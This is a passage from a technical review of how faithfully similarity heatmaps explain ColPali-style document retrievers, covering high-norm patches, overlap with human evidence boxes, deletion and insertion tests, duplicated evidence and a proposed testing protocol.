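SigLIP, the image encoder in ColPali, may produce abnormally large vectors by a different mechanism. In *Tango*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined SigLIP encoders inside video models and found that some of the patches receiving the most attention stayed in the same places near the corners, whatever the video showed. They traced these patches to the position vectors that the encoder adds at the start, a few of which are exceptionally long, rather than to neurons in a later layer. Wu and colleagues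 found the problem "substantially more severe" in SigLIP 2 than in DINOv2, and one version of SigLIP 2 had two separate sources of long vectors. The released SigLIP 2 models have no registers.

### Do they explain ColPali's stray peaks?

It is unknown whether high-norm patches cause the spurious peaks on the maps of ColPali and similar retrievers. Faysse and colleagues suggested that reused background patches caused the bright white squares on one page, and *NeoMME* suggests something similar about its own maps, but neither tested the idea. The model in *NeoMME* is a single network trained from scratch, without a separate image encoder, so findings about CLIP or SigLIP may not apply to it.

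In ColPali, the effect of the long vectors would also have to survive a language model, and the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. Luo and colleagues found that LLaVA's language model gave patches with vector lengths above 100 about seven times as much attention as other patches, and they report consistent results for CLIP and SigLIP encoders. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely disregards such patches and develops attention sinks of its own. Both studied models that generate text, and ColPali's retrieval training could have strengthened the effect or removed it.

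The O-shaped group of odd patches near the bottom-left corner in ColPali stays in the same place from page to page. This is easier to explain if position vectors cause the pattern than if the model stores information in whichever patches happen to be blank. But Yin and colleagues didn't examine ColPali, and an unusual average in a region doesn't show that the vectors there are long.

A decisive test could use Zimmermann and Boussard's pages with one printed word, on which any peak away from the word is spurious. The first step is to record the norm (length) of every patch vector at each layer and check whether spurious peaks fall on high-norm patches more often than on other blank patches. Even a strong match wouldn't settle whether the large vectors cause the peaks, because both might tend to occur in the margins for separate reasons.

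The second step is to move the long vectors and redraw the maps for the same images. If register neurons produce the vectors, the tester can use Jiang and colleagues' method to shift them to other blank patches, or into an extra token that the software removes before the language model. If position vectors are the cause, the tester can replace the abnormal position vectors with typical ones. An equally large edit to random neurons would serve as a control. The tester would also need to check that the retriever still ranks about as well as before, since a damaged model might also produce different peaks.

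If the spurious peaks moved or disappeared along with the long vectors, high-norm patches would be their cause. Otherwise, the ordinary mixing of context between patches would be the more likely explanation. Comparing the MaxSim scores before and after the edit would also show whether the content of those patches had affected the ranking or only the heatmap.

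## Comparing heatmaps with boxes drawn by people

An artificial page with one marked patch shows clearly where a map should peak. For real documents, researchers usually compare maps with boxes around the content that answers a question. Georgiou reports the most encouraging result of this kind, using the patch similarities of ColQwen3-4B, a newer retriever of ColPali's type, to select passages from scientific papers. The selection matched the box marking the evidence reasonably well for 59.7% of 1,619 questions. Georgiou reports 6.7% for one randomly chosen region.

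### IoU, coverage and the pointing game

IoU divides the overlap between the selection and the box by the total area the two cover together, whereas coverage divides it by the area of the box alone. If a page has 1,024 patches and the evidence box covers 40 of them, coverage divides the overlap by 40, while IoU divides it by 40 plus the number of selected patches outside the box.

| Patches selected from the map | IoU | Coverage |
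|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 40, and nothing else | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All 40, plus 40 others | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The whole page | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Coverage doesn't penalise a selection for being too large, so it means little without the size of the selection. A random 30% of the patches would cover 30% of the box on average.

The pointing game measures only whether the map's brightest point lies inside the box. A random point's chance of success equals the box's share of the page, which is 4% in this example but can be much higher. *Emerging Region Retrieval from Next-Token-Prediction* (Jian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence boxes in one large collection cover 16% of the page on average, and 45% in its pharmaceutical documents.

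People also disagree about where the boxes should go. Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) compared annotators who had marked the same page for the same query in *ViDoRe V3*, a benchmark of 26,000 document pages and 3,099 queries. They merged each person's boxes into one zone and found an average IoU of 0.50 between zones and an average F1 of 0.60, where F1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. If every pair had an IoU of 0.50, F1 would be 0.67, so agreement must have varied a good deal from page to page. The annotators mostly agreed on the relevant content, but some drew tight boxes and others included the surroundings. A map that reaches an IoU of 0.5 therefore agrees with a person about as well as a second person does.

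### What the 59.7% measures

Georgiou gives the software the correct page, so the experiment tests only whether the map finds the right place on it. An OCR system (software that reads printed text) first divides the page into regions such as paragraphs, tables and captions. The method then scores each region from the patches it covers and keeps those that pass a threshold, set at the 50th percentile in the main experiment. It needs no extra training.

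The 6.7% baseline was calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that a page has 15 regions and only one is right. But the heatmap method returns more than one region. With ColQwen3-4B, the regions it keeps contain 71% of the text the OCR system found. A fair baseline would keep the same amount of text, chosen at random.

How much this matters depends on how the paper gets a single IoU from several regions, which it describes inconsistently. It defines mean IoU as an average over the selected regions, but its error analysis refers to the top-ranked region, and its introduction describes the 59.7% as a share of retrieved regions.

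Another possible reading is that the software counted only the best-matching region among those it kept. Results from an ablation, which varies parts of the method to see what each contributes, suggest this. On 80 of the questions, Georgiou lowered the threshold to the 25th percentile, which admitted nearly every region. The selection reached an IoU of 0.5 for 68.8% of the questions, and the mean IoU was 0.605. An average over nearly every region on a page could hardly be that high, since most regions don't touch the evidence box. The results were also identical under two ways of scoring regions, although a different scoring rule should sometimes change which region ranks first.

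If so, a filter scores best on this measure by keeping as much as possible. None of the stricter settings scored above 68.8%, and two scored below it. The failure counts from the full experiment also support this. For 414 questions, no OCR region matched the evidence box well enough. For the other 1,205 (74.4%), returning every region on the page would have included a match without any heatmap.

These counts also contain better evidence for the heatmap than the headline does. Among the 1,205 questions with a matching region, the filter discarded that region only 73 times, or 6%, while discarding 29% of the text. Random deletion would have lost it roughly 350 times. So the similarities probably do help to locate the evidence. Part of the advantage may come from size, because a region takes the score of its brightest patch and a large region has more patches to draw on. (The counts also imply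 that some kept region matched for 69.9% of the questions, not 59.7%, so the paper seems to use more than one definition of success.)

Results varied widely between fields. ColQwen3-4B reached an IoU of 0.5 for 78.1% of the questions on electrical engineering papers but only 28.7% on mathematics papers. ColModernVBERT, a retriever about one-sixteenth the size, was far behind on electrical engineering (42.9%) but nearly level on mathematics (27.1%). Georgiou suggests small regions and dense notation as causes but leaves the question open. Missing OCR regions account for 85% of the failures in the error analysis, so the mathematics result may depend as much on how the OCR system split up equations as on the heatmap.

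### The limit set by patch size

Even a perfect patch map can't trace a box exactly, because it can only select whole patches. For a region $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, and patches of side $s$, Georgiou gives this limit on the region's share of the patches that cover it:

$$\frac{w\,h}{(w+s)(h+s)}$$

Patches are 14 pixels wide on ColPali's resized page. For a table cell of 100 × 30 pixels, the formula gives an IoU of 3,000 / (114 × 44), or about 0.60, for a map that lights up exactly the patches touching the cell.

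The formula's 0.60 is a typical IoU, not a true maximum, because the denominator is the average covering area over all positions. Depending on its position, the cell touches eight or nine columns of patches and three or four rows, so between 24 and 36 patches cover it, and the IoU of the perfect map ranges from 0.43 to 0.64. For a label of 50 × 20 pixels, the formula gives 0.46, and a perfect map would fall below the usual 0.5 threshold in about 43% of positions.

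This limit applies when a tester compares the patches themselves with a box. It doesn't cap the 59.7%, because Georgiou uses patches only to choose among OCR regions, whose edges don't have to follow the grid.

### Training the map to resemble human judgement

*Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity maps with boxes people drew on 250 query–page pairs. Two annotators saw the query, the page and the correct answer, and drew boxes around everything relevant. They marked each box as explicit if its content matched the query directly, or implicit if the connection had to be inferred. The annotators' boxes had an average IoU of 0.66 with each other, and a senior annotator settled the differences.

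Cui and colleagues argue that ColQwen2.5, a successor to ColQwen2, favours literal matches. For a query about what the symbol ε represents in the bottleneck of an autoencoder (a kind of neural network), the map highlights the printed word "bottleneck" but neither the small ε nor the encoder–decoder labels. For a query about what the restaurant chain Shake Shack has done to welcome gay customers, the map highlights the chain's name but not "LGBT".

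Their remedy, called AGREE, trains the retriever's map to resemble the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model that answers questions about images. For each patch $j$, they average its similarity over all $N_q$ query tokens:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{i=1}^{N_q} q_i\cdot d_j$$

They then add to the usual training loss a term that falls as the pattern of these averages comes to resemble the attention pattern $A$:

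$$1-\frac{s\cdot A}{\|s\|\,\|A\|}$$

When both maps selected the same share of patches, the retrained map covered significantly more of the boxes people drew than ColQwen2.5's map. The gain appeared for both explicit and implicit matches. But the 250 pairs came from the same collections as the training data, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar documents.

Retrieval improved too. On ViDoRe V2, a benchmark with queries that often require more than matching words, the average nDCG for the first result alone rose from 54.81 to 61.84. The gain was uneven across the four tasks:

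| Task | Queries | ColQwen2.5 | With AGREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental and social reports, human-written queries | 52 | 58.33 | 71.80 |
| Environmental and social reports, other queries | 228 | 51.75 | 60.09 |
| Economics reports | 232 | 52.59 | 59.05 |
| Biomedical reports | 640 | 56.56 | 56.41 |

The average weights each task equally, so nearly half of the gain comes from the 52 human-written queries, while the largest task shows no gain. On the easier first version of ViDoRe, the average rose only from 83.28 to 83.81.

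The retrained map is clearly more plausible, and Cui and colleagues use the word "plausibility" for what coverage measures. It is harder to say whether the map is also more faithful. Unlike CLIP Surgery, which draws its map from an altered copy of the network, AGREE changes the retriever that people use, so the new similarities enter the new score just as the old ones entered the old score. At this last step, the old and new maps are equally faithful.

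The added loss also acts on each patch's average similarity across the query tokens, whereas MaxSim uses each token's highest similarity to any patch. In a ten-token query, a patch with a similarity of 0.5 to every token averages 0.5, but it contributes nothing to the score if other patches match each token better. A patch with 0.9 for one token and 0.2 for the other nine averages only 0.27, yet it may supply that token's maximum. Training can therefore brighten a region on the averaged map without making the score depend on it more. A patch in the right place also satisfies the loss equally well whether its similarity comes from its own content or from information it has absorbed from elsewhere on the page.

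Cui and colleagues infer from the coverage results that the retriever learns which regions contribute to the match. Better rankings are consistent with this inference, but a smaller model can also improve by imitating a larger one in ways that have little to do with the highlighted regions. Removing those regions and scoring the page again would show which explanation is right.

### Good ranking without good localisation

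A newer benchmark, ViDoRe-V3-Region, lets researchers measure localisation and page ranking separately. Jian and colleagues built it from the eight public collections of ViDoRe V3. A layout detector that did not see the queries divided 19,252 pages into 200,682 regions. A vision-language model then rated the regions that overlapped a human evidence box, and two annotators reviewed every rating and decided which regions were relevant.

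Labelling regions this way avoids some of the problems with box edges. Only 52% of the original boxes had any layout region with an IoU of 0.5 or more, so even the best possible region would often fail an IoU test.

Jian and colleagues also trained a retriever, GARRET, with an auxiliary model that must predict the question and answer from the regions the retriever rates highly. Page ranking uses all the region embeddings together with 100 summary embeddings per page. Their ablations compare three kinds of training:

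| Training signal | Top region on a relevant page is relevant (%) | Page ranking (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| Page labels only | 59.86 | 56.97 |
| Page labels and question–answer prediction | 69.52 | 57.17 |
| Page labels and machine-made region labels | 69.23 | 55.04 |

Adding question–answer prediction improved localisation of the evidence people chose by almost ten points, but page ranking by only 0.2. Region labels improved localisation nearly as much but made page ranking slightly worse. So although AGREE improved both, better localisation does not reliably come with better page ranking.

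In the main results on this benchmark, GARRET's region ranking scored 41.15, ahead of ColQwen2.5 at 38.32 and ColPali at 31.51. These results don't test ordinary heatmaps, because the two older retrievers encoded each region as a separate cropped image, while a heatmap comes from patches that the model encoded as part of a whole page.

Jian and colleagues show whole-page maps for two queries, using each patch's average similarity to the query. ColQwen2.5 fails the pointing game on both because its maps peak in the blank upper-left margin of one page and the blank space above the header of the other. GARRET's maps both peak inside the evidence box. GARRET's developers chose the examples, so they show that such misses occur but not how often.

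### Heatmaps as training labels

In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) use retrieval heatmaps to train another model. The model predicts a heatmap of the evidence relevant to a question, uses it to reweight the patches, and predicts a box around the answer. It then reads the answer from that box alone. Since no dataset had labels for the first step, they trained the model to reproduce heatmaps from ColSmol-500M, a small late-interaction retriever.

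Before choosing this retriever, they measured how much of the answer box fell within the brightest 30% of each candidate's map, with and without a clean-up step. These are the results on the training pages:

| Source of the map | Raw map | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| ColQwen2.5 | 29.7% | 74.4% |
| ColSmol-500M | 41.6% | 78.4% |

A random 30% of the page would cover 30% of the answer box on average, so the raw ColQwen2.5 map did no better than chance. The test is strict, because evidence relevant to a question can extend well beyond the answer. The answer boxes came from matching the answer text to OCR output, and about 86% were acceptable in an audit of 200 examples.

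The clean-up dims areas of uniform colour and removes a border around the page. Neither step depends on the question, yet together they account for most of the apparent accuracy. After the clean-up, about 57% of the ColQwen2.5 map is close to zero. If the answers all lay in the remaining 43%, choosing 30% of the page at random from that part would cover about 70% of the answer (30/43). So the 74.4% may largely reflect how rarely answers appear on blank paper or in the margins.

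Errors in such labels can spread. If the retriever's map has a false peak on a logo, the training loss rewards the new model for reproducing it. The new model then gives the logo more weight when locating the answer, and if it puts the box in the wrong place, the last step has no access to the rest of the page. Someone who compared the two models' maps might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, although the new model learned its map from the retriever.

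In this system the harm is probably modest. In tests of the chosen design, going from no heatmap supervision to full supervision raised average coverage of the answer box only from 14.4% to 15.6%, so the labels, right or wrong, seem to have limited influence. They still have some, since accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.1% when Indrehus and colleagues masked the predicted heatmap wherever it overlapped the retriever's map.

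### Why agreement with people cannot establish faithfulness

People draw an evidence box based on the query, the page, and sometimes the correct answer. They know nothing about the retriever, so the box is the same for every model, including two models that return the page for different reasons. A heatmap's agreement with the box therefore can't show what a particular model relied on.

A heatmap can match the boxes people drew perfectly even when the model has used a shortcut. If every company's quarterly report contains the same table, the map for "revenue" can peak on the Q3 cell and score a hit in the pointing game, even though the company name in the header determined which report ranked first.

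Even a map restricted to the best matches can fail to show the shortcut, because information mixes between patches. If the patch on the revenue cell has picked up the company's identity from the header, it may also be the best match for the company's name, and the whole score would then seem to come from the cell.

A faithful map can also disagree with the box because valid evidence lies outside it. The revenue figure might appear both in the table and in a sentence further down. If the annotator boxes the table and the retriever relies on the sentence, an accurate map counts as a miss. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) allow for such repetition in *DocAttriBench*, a benchmark for models that answer questions about documents. They accept any valid box when they check their evidence labels against human judgement, and their software drops questions for which two parts of the page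 are almost equally important to the answer.

Careful annotation can make such omissions rare. Jian and colleagues reviewed 1,028 unlabelled query–region pairs that three retrievers had ranked highly for 100 queries, and found no missed evidence. On a benchmark like that, a peak outside the boxes probably marks something people wouldn't accept as evidence. The retriever may still have used it, for instance if it is a logo or a blank patch that stores a summary of the page.

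De Grandis and colleagues test separately whether their selected evidence agrees with human judgement and whether masking it makes the model's answer less likely. Retrieval heatmaps need a masking test too, because a person's box would stay the same even if nothing inside it affected the retriever's output.

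## Removing patches to see whether the score changes

A deletion test removes the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. The result depends on the model as well as the map, unlike a measure of how well the map matches a box drawn by a person.

### Deletion and insertion step by step

A deletion test removes patches in order from brightest to dimmest on the heatmap and scores the image again after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

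Testers usually summarise the result as the area under the curve (AUC). Let $S_k$ be the score after removing $k$ of the $n$ patches, so $S_0$ is the score of the intact image and $S_n$ the score of the blank one. The rescaled score and the area are

$$\hat S_k = \frac{S_k - S_n}{S_0 - S_n}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\hat S_{k-1}+\hat S_k}{2}$$

A faithful map should have a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Rescaling the scores matters for late interaction because even irrelevant pages have MaxSim scores well above zero.

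The area means little by itself, since removing enough of any image lowers the score. The tester therefore needs to repeat the test with patches in random order, and again with a trivial map that ignores the query. For documents, a good trivial map is ink density, the share of each patch that is dark. These invented deletion results show why both controls are necessary:

| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
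|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Ink density | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.63 |

Removing patches in the order given by the heatmap works far better than removing them in random order, but barely better than removing them in order of ink density. Much of the page is blank, so any method that removes print before blank paper will do well on this test.

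### Dropping vectors or masking pixels

A tester can remove a patch by dropping its stored vector from the index and recomputing MaxSim, which takes almost no time. The tester can also cover the patch's pixels and encode the whole page again, which takes one run of the model per step.

Dropping vectors tests only the last step of the calculation, and for a single token's map the result is known in advance. If the tester drops any $k$ vectors, at least one of the $k+1$ patches most similar to the token remains, so the token's maximum can't fall below the $(k+1)$-th highest similarity. Dropping the brightest patches first lowers the maximum to exactly that value, so every single-token map drawn from the stored vectors gets a perfect result, including one that peaks on a blank margin.

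Dropping vectors is more informative for a whole-query map, because the map can omit matches that contribute to the score, such as the dark patch that decided the ranking in the earlier two-page example. ColPali's six instruction embeddings should stay in the index throughout, because they can still supply a query token's maximum similarity after the patches are removed.

Masking a patch's pixels before encoding tests the whole model, and it can give a different result from dropping the patch's vector after encoding, because self-attention mixes information between patches. Suppose "revenue" is printed in one patch and a neighbouring patch's vector also encodes the word. Dropping the first patch's vector might lower the token's maximum similarity only from 0.80 to 0.78, because the neighbour's vector still matches the token. Masking the printed word could weaken both matches and lower the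 maximum to 0.35.

The disagreement can also go the other way when a blank patch stores a summary of the page. Dropping its vector may lower the score a lot, but painting the patch white changes nothing because it is already white. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the matched patch is one patch away from the word, as for "health" in the query that Qiao and colleagues examined, because covering only that patch would leave the word legible.

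In *Towards Storage-Efficient Visual Document Retrieval*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) merged patches at different stages of the retriever, keeping one vector for every nine. Average nDCG on six tasks was 59.1 when they merged before the image encoder and 81.4 when they merged the finished embeddings. Merging patches is different from deleting them, and merging early also blurs small print, but the gap suggests that results from removing stored vectors don't carry over to removing pixels.

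The same paper includes something close to a random-order control. Ma and colleagues randomly dropped ColQwen2's patch vectors on two document-search tasks, and nDCG fell by less than two points as long as at least half remained. *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with average retrieval quality of 0.56 using all or half of the vectors and 0.45 using a tenth. These experiments removed vectors from every page in the collection, so all the scores could fall together without changing the ranking. A deletion test removes vectors from only one page, so that page could drop in the ranking sooner.

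### Which score to track

The quantity to measure after removing patches depends on what the map is supposed to explain. For a map of one token, it is that token's maximum similarity to any patch. For a whole-query map, it is the page score, including the special tokens' contributions.

To explain why a page ranked first, the tester should track its margin over the next-ranked page. Masking patches on one page leaves the other pages' scores unchanged, so the margin falls by exactly as much as the page's score. But the margin also shows whether that fall is large enough to change which page ranks first. In Hugging Face's question about a graph's vertical axis, the top page would have lost first place if its score had fallen by just over 11%.

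Removing content from one page can lower the margin even if that content didn't distinguish the two pages. If both have the same heading, masking it only on the winner lowers the margin, although the heading gave neither page an advantage. Masking the heading on both pages corrects for this.

### What recent tests have found

Nobody appears to have published a deletion or insertion test of ColPali-type heatmaps. Georgiou evaluated such maps by their overlap with bounding boxes, as did Cui and colleagues. The available deletion and insertion results come from CLIP and from models that generate text.

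Imran and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP on image–text retrieval with MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Their method, MMEL, refines Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method for CLIP. On image retrieval, MMEL scored almost the same as the better version of Grad-ECLIP, with a deletion area of 0.0992 versus 0.0996 and an insertion area of 0.1296 versus 0.1292. Imran and Lee also report that MMEL lowers Grad-ECLIP's deletion area by 17.2%, but no comparison in their tables gives that figure.

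More importantly for heatmaps, Imran and Lee describe the MS COCO results as a test of text explanations, so they presumably removed words from captions and not patches from photographs. Their results for image explanations come from classifying ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 0.3115 | 0.3832 |
| Grad-ECLIP, better version | 0.2464 | 0.3838 |
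| MMEL | 0.2346 | 0.3825 |

CLIP Surgery's developers had compared its maps only with human outlines. The method matches the other two on insertion but does clearly worse on deletion. Its maps seem to highlight enough of the object for CLIP to recognise it, but miss other evidence that CLIP can still use when the highlighted patches are removed.

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that writes answers to questions about photographs. Shen removed patches from the photographs, or restored them to blurred copies, and measured how probable the model's original answer remained. The test also included maps of where people looked for the answer. These are the areas over the first 30% of patches:

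| Source of the map | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout (attention combined across layers) | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Raw attention | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The human maps did best, both here and when Shen stopped at 5% or 15%, although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. A map can therefore do well in these tests without using any information from the model, as long as the model relies on roughly the evidence people would choose. This is another reason to include a control that ignores the model.

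Gong and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the two tests ranked some methods differently on MS COCO photographs. Removing 30% of the pixels left a rescaled score of 58 for attention rollout and 73 for TAM, a method that reads words out of the model's internal patch vectors, so rollout did better on deletion. But TAM did better on insertion, where restoring 30% of the pixels to a blank image brought the score to 45 for TAM and 38 for rollout.

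None of these three papers reports results for covering patches in random order. Their tests can therefore rank methods against each other, but they can't show how much of the score change would have come from covering any patches.

### Blank patches as unfamiliar input

The main objection to deletion tests is that a partly blanked image is unlike the images the model was trained on. The score may then fall because of the blanking itself, not because the removed patches contained the evidence.

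Gong and colleagues' insertion results on OpenPSG, another of their datasets, show that this is a real problem. With all seven methods, restoring the most important 5% of pixels to a blank image made the model's original output less probable than it was with the blank image alone. AttnLRP had the worst result at 5% (−11.8) but the best at 30% (39.7). A few scattered pixels on a blank background evidently disrupt the model's output, however important those pixels are.

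One reply is to make only small changes. In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report deletion and insertion at 10%, 20% and 30%, arguing that larger masks and unnatural fills can dominate the result. Small deletions can still show differences between methods. With Qwen2-VL-2B, removing 10% of each photograph cut the probability of the word under study to about 30% of its original value with their method and 39% with TAM. Small insertions don't avoid the problem, because restoring 5% of an image leaves 95% of it blank.

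Another option is to fill the removed patches with something more natural, such as a blurred copy of the image or an infilled background. The choice of fill can affect the result, so *Learn to Rank* (2026) repeats its tests with black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. Natural fills are easier to find for scanned pages, because blank space is normal on a page. Covering a line of print with the page's background colour probably produces an image similar to the retriever's training data, unlike putting a black square in the middle of a photograph.

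The most useful safeguard is probably to compare the result with that of a random mask of the same area and a similar shape, which makes the page look unusual in much the same way. If the mask based on the heatmap lowers the score much more than the random one, the page's unusual appearance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The shape matters because fifty scattered squares create many more artificial edges than one solid block.

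#### Remove and retrain

Images with missing pixels are unfamiliar to a model trained on intact ones, and the most thorough remedy was to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this method as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls.

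But retraining changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR evaluates a series of new models, so it mainly shows which pixels are informative in the dataset, not which ones the original model used. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that a retrained model can pick up cues from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a map always removes the outline of a bird, the model can learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the gap.

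ROAR also tends to favour blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). This is consistent with an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where two methods with smooth maps did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed method. Smoothing the detailed maps closed the gap, although it added no information about the model.

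ROAR requires too much training for most users of retrievers anyway. The 2018 paper trained five models for each method and level of removal, so five levels would mean 25 training runs per type of map. A single run in Qiao and colleagues' reproduction of ColPali used 127,460 query–page pairs.

### Evidence that appears twice

If a word appears twice on a page, removing either instance may barely change the score, even though the model depends on the word. MaxSim makes this problem worse because the remaining instance can supply almost the same maximum as the removed one. A likely example is the "hour" map in the *ColPali* paper, which shows matches on both "hourly" and "hours".

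Pages usually seem to have many patches that match a query almost equally well. For 1,000 pages, Ma and colleagues took each patch's highest similarity to any query token and rescaled the values on each page to run from 0 to 1. On average, about 37 patches per page scored above 0.9, which would be 5% of the 736 patches on one page they illustrate. They also found that dropping the patches rated least useful for a set of machine-written queries worked worse than dropping patches at random. Their explanation is that similar patches get similar ratings, so dropping patches by rating removes a whole group of similar ones, while dropping them at random usually leaves a few.

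Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often redundancy makes masking tests misleading on long documents. They gave models six pages containing a fact and at least one copy of it, then covered either the location listed in the benchmark or every known location. In all four models, 41–56% of the correct answers survived when the listed location was covered but not when every known location was. Random masks of the same area changed only 3.7–10.1%.

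The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose inputs that contained copies. The models also wrote answers rather than ranking pages. But such copies are common in practice. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the questions had a copy of a required fact outside the listed location, and in financial reports the share was about half.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether a region is necessary from whether the model depends on the fact printed there. Masking one region tests only whether that region is necessary. Masking every copy of the fact tests whether the model depends on it, but neither test can show which copy the model used. For a retriever, the index partly shows this because it identifies the patch that supplied each maximum, but it doesn't show where that patch's content came from.

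Redundancy can also make deletion and insertion favour different maps. In this invented example, "revenue" appears twice and "2019" once:

| Query token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "revenue" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "2019" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The page scores 1.3. Suppose one map highlights patches 1 and 3, and another highlights both copies of "revenue", patches 1 and 2.

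| Highlighted patches | Score without them | Score with only them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Removing patches 1 and 2 lowers the score more, so deletion favours the second map. But patches 1 and 3 are enough to produce the full score, so insertion favours the first. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that deletion and insertion measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice between them must be justified by how people will use the explanation. Someone who wants to know whether a page would still rank first without a certain table needs a deletion test, while someone choosing a short excerpt to represent the page needs an insertion test.

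Both kinds of test can succeed on documents without copies. De Grandis and colleagues covered the evidence regions in their benchmark and found that the answer became less probable in 98.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 88.9% for InternVL2.5-8B. Showing only the evidence made the answer slightly more probable on average than showing the full page. Both percentages would probably be lower on ordinary documents, because De Grandis and colleagues selected the regions by masking them and filtered out ambiguous questions. Yuan and colleagues found that the benchmark retained 68% of the questions without copies, but only 37% of those with them.

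Redundancy can also be used to excuse a poor result. *GRAPE* (2026), which uses similarity maps to explain a chest X-ray classifier, had a deletion area 3.1 percentage points higher than that of the comparison method. The paper attributes this to evidence spread over many prototypes (learned reference patterns). This may be right, but an unfaithful map would produce the same result. Removing all the supposedly redundant evidence at once can distinguish between the two explanations. Methods that average over masks of many sizes address the problem more systematically.

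### A protocol for 100 query–page pairs

The following test is small enough for a team that uses ColPali or a similar retriever to run. The thresholds are suggestions, since there are no standard ones.

1. Choose 100 queries for which the retriever ranks the correct page first, with no more than two from the same document. Choose them before looking at any heatmaps. Record each page's score and its margin over the next page.
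2. Use the same whole-query map that users see. Starting from the brightest patch, mask each patch together with its eight neighbours until the mask covers 5% of the page, about 51 patches for ColPali. Including the neighbours allows for matches that are one patch off. Repeat at 2% and 10%.
3. Build the controls in the same way. One mask starts from the patches with the most ink. Ten others start from random printed patches and cover about as much ink as the heatmap's mask.
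4. Fill each mask with the page's background colour, encode the page again and compute the full MaxSim score, including special tokens. Repeat everything with a blurred fill. With twelve masks, three sizes and two fills, this takes 72 encodings per page, or 7,200 in total.
5. Count the pages on which the heatmap's mask lowers the score more than the average random mask does, and the pages on which it lowers the score more than the ink mask does. Count ties as losses. Also count how often each mask costs the page first place.
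6. Where the heatmap's mask has little effect, search the page for other copies of the highlighted content, check them by eye and mask them all together. Give the controls the same extra area, and report these results separately.

The map passes if it wins on at least 70 of the 100 pages against each control, at the 5% size and with both fills. If it wins on exactly 70, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 60–78%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The team should set this criterion before running the test and shouldn't switch to the 2% or 10% results if the 5% result is disappointing. Swapping the query or randomising the model's weights would check for other faults.

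Dropping the stored vectors of the same patches is also useful and requires no further encoding. If this lowers the score much more than dropping the controls' vectors does, but masking the pixels makes no such difference, the map correctly shows which embeddings produced the score, though their content probably came from elsewhere on the page. The team could still use the map to debug the index, but shouldn't present the highlighted print to users as the reason the page was returned.

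## Dividing the score among word and patch pairs

Masking can produce an explanation as well as test one. If a tester hides words as well as patches and records the similarity score each time, the results show which combinations of words and patches raise or lower the score, which a map with one value per patch can't show.

Suppose a CLIP-type model compares the text "cat ball" with a photograph that has a cat in patch 1 and a ball in patch 2. These are invented contributions to the similarity:

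| | Patch 1 (cat) | Patch 2 (ball) |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| "ball" | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| **Total for the patch** | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The cat patch raises the score when paired with the word "cat" and lowers it when paired with "ball", but a map of the totals gives both patches the same colour. A model in which all four pairs contributed +0.02 would produce an identical map. If the user shortened the query to "ball", however, the cat patch would lower the first model's score by 0.06 and raise the second's by 0.02.

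Measuring one pair takes four scores. Suppose the similarity is 0.23 with both "cat" and patch 1 visible, 0.12 with only the word, 0.11 with only the patch and 0.10 with neither. The pair's contribution, called an interaction, is 0.23 − 0.12 − 0.11 + 0.10 = 0.10. The subtraction removes what the word and the patch each add alone.

A patch-to-token similarity map has one value for each pair of patch and token. ColPali computes its score by adding up the highest value for each query token. CLIP doesn't use any of these values to compute its score, so an explanation of CLIP has to divide the score among pairs some other way.

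### Early pairwise methods

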